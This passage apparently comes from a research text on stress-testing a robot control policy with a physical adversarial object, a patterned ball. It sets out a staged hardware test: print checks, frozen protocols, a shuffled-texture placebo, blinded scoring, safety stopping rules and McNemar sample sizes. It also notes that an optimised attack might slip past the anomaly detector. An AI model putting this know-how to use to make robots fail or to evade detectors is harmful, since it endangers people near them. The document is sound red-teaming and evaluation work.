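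The twelve conditions were also ordinary changes, not optimised attacks. An attack search might find an image that looks normal to the anomaly detector but still makes the policy fail, so RoboART's accuracy may not carry over to attacks.

### A staged hardware test

A hardware test of one finished attack takes far fewer rollouts than the search that produced it. For an object such as the textured ball, it could have four stages:

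1. Check the print. The tester photographs the printed object with the robot's own cameras and runs the policy on the photographs without moving the robot. If the object changes the policy's actions no more than a plain one does, printing has probably destroyed the pattern. The tester can correct the colours and print again, and should count these policy calls as part of the search.
2. Freeze everything. The tester fixes the object, tasks, starting positions, scoring rules and analysis. From then on, any change to the attack requires new starting positions.
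3. Run a restrained pilot. The robot makes a few attempts with low speed and force limits, light objects and nobody within reach. The pilot shows how the robot behaves when it fails, and its results don't count towards the final rates.
4. Run the main comparison. At every starting position, the robot attempts the task once with no object, once with a placebo and once with the attack, in random order.

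The placebo should match the attack in everything except the pattern. The placebo ball should have the same size, weight, material and position, with its texture cut into small squares and shuffled to remove the pattern but keep the colours. A plain ball would be a useful fourth condition, since a shuffled texture may itself be distracting.

A placebo ball with a shuffled texture also helps keep the scorer from knowing which condition they are judging. One person can choose the ball by code number and place it on the table, while another scores the trial without knowing whether the ball is the attack or the placebo. The scorer can still tell when there is no ball, so the main comparison should be between the attack and the placebo.

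The speed and force limits must be the same in all three conditions. Strict limits alone can make a policy fail, because it was trained on demonstrations at normal speed. The tester should therefore measure clean success with and without the limits before the main comparison. If the limits reduce it sharply, the results will be a poor guide to how the robot behaves in normal use.

The tester also needs separate rules for stopping for safety and for stopping because the result is clear. Contact with a person or damage to the robot should end the test immediately, and the report should include that trial. Several failures in a row with no object on the table should pause the test while someone checks the motors and cameras. The tester could plan one statistical check halfway through, stop if the p-value is below 0.01, and otherwise use a threshold of 0.04 at the end, so that the two thresholds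 add up to 5%.

Suppose the tester expects the policy to fail 50% of the time with the placebo and 75% with the attack. If the two outcomes in each pair are independent, the policy fails only with the attack in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of pairs and only with the placebo in 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so half the pairs are discordant. By the approximation for the exact McNemar test, the tester then needs 65 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The halfway check raises this to about 70.

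Seventy starting positions could come from 14 tasks with five positions each. Testing every position under three conditions requires 210 trials, or ten and a half hours if each trial takes three minutes including the reset.

Seventy pairs are enough for a claim about those 14 tasks. A claim about new tasks would need 126 pairs, or about 26 tasks, if episodes of the same task had a correlation of 0.2.

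If the attack raised the failure rate only from 50% to 60%, the test would need about 400 pairs, or 60 hours of robot time for the three conditions. It may then take less robot time to run fewer real trials and use them to correct the results of a large simulated test.
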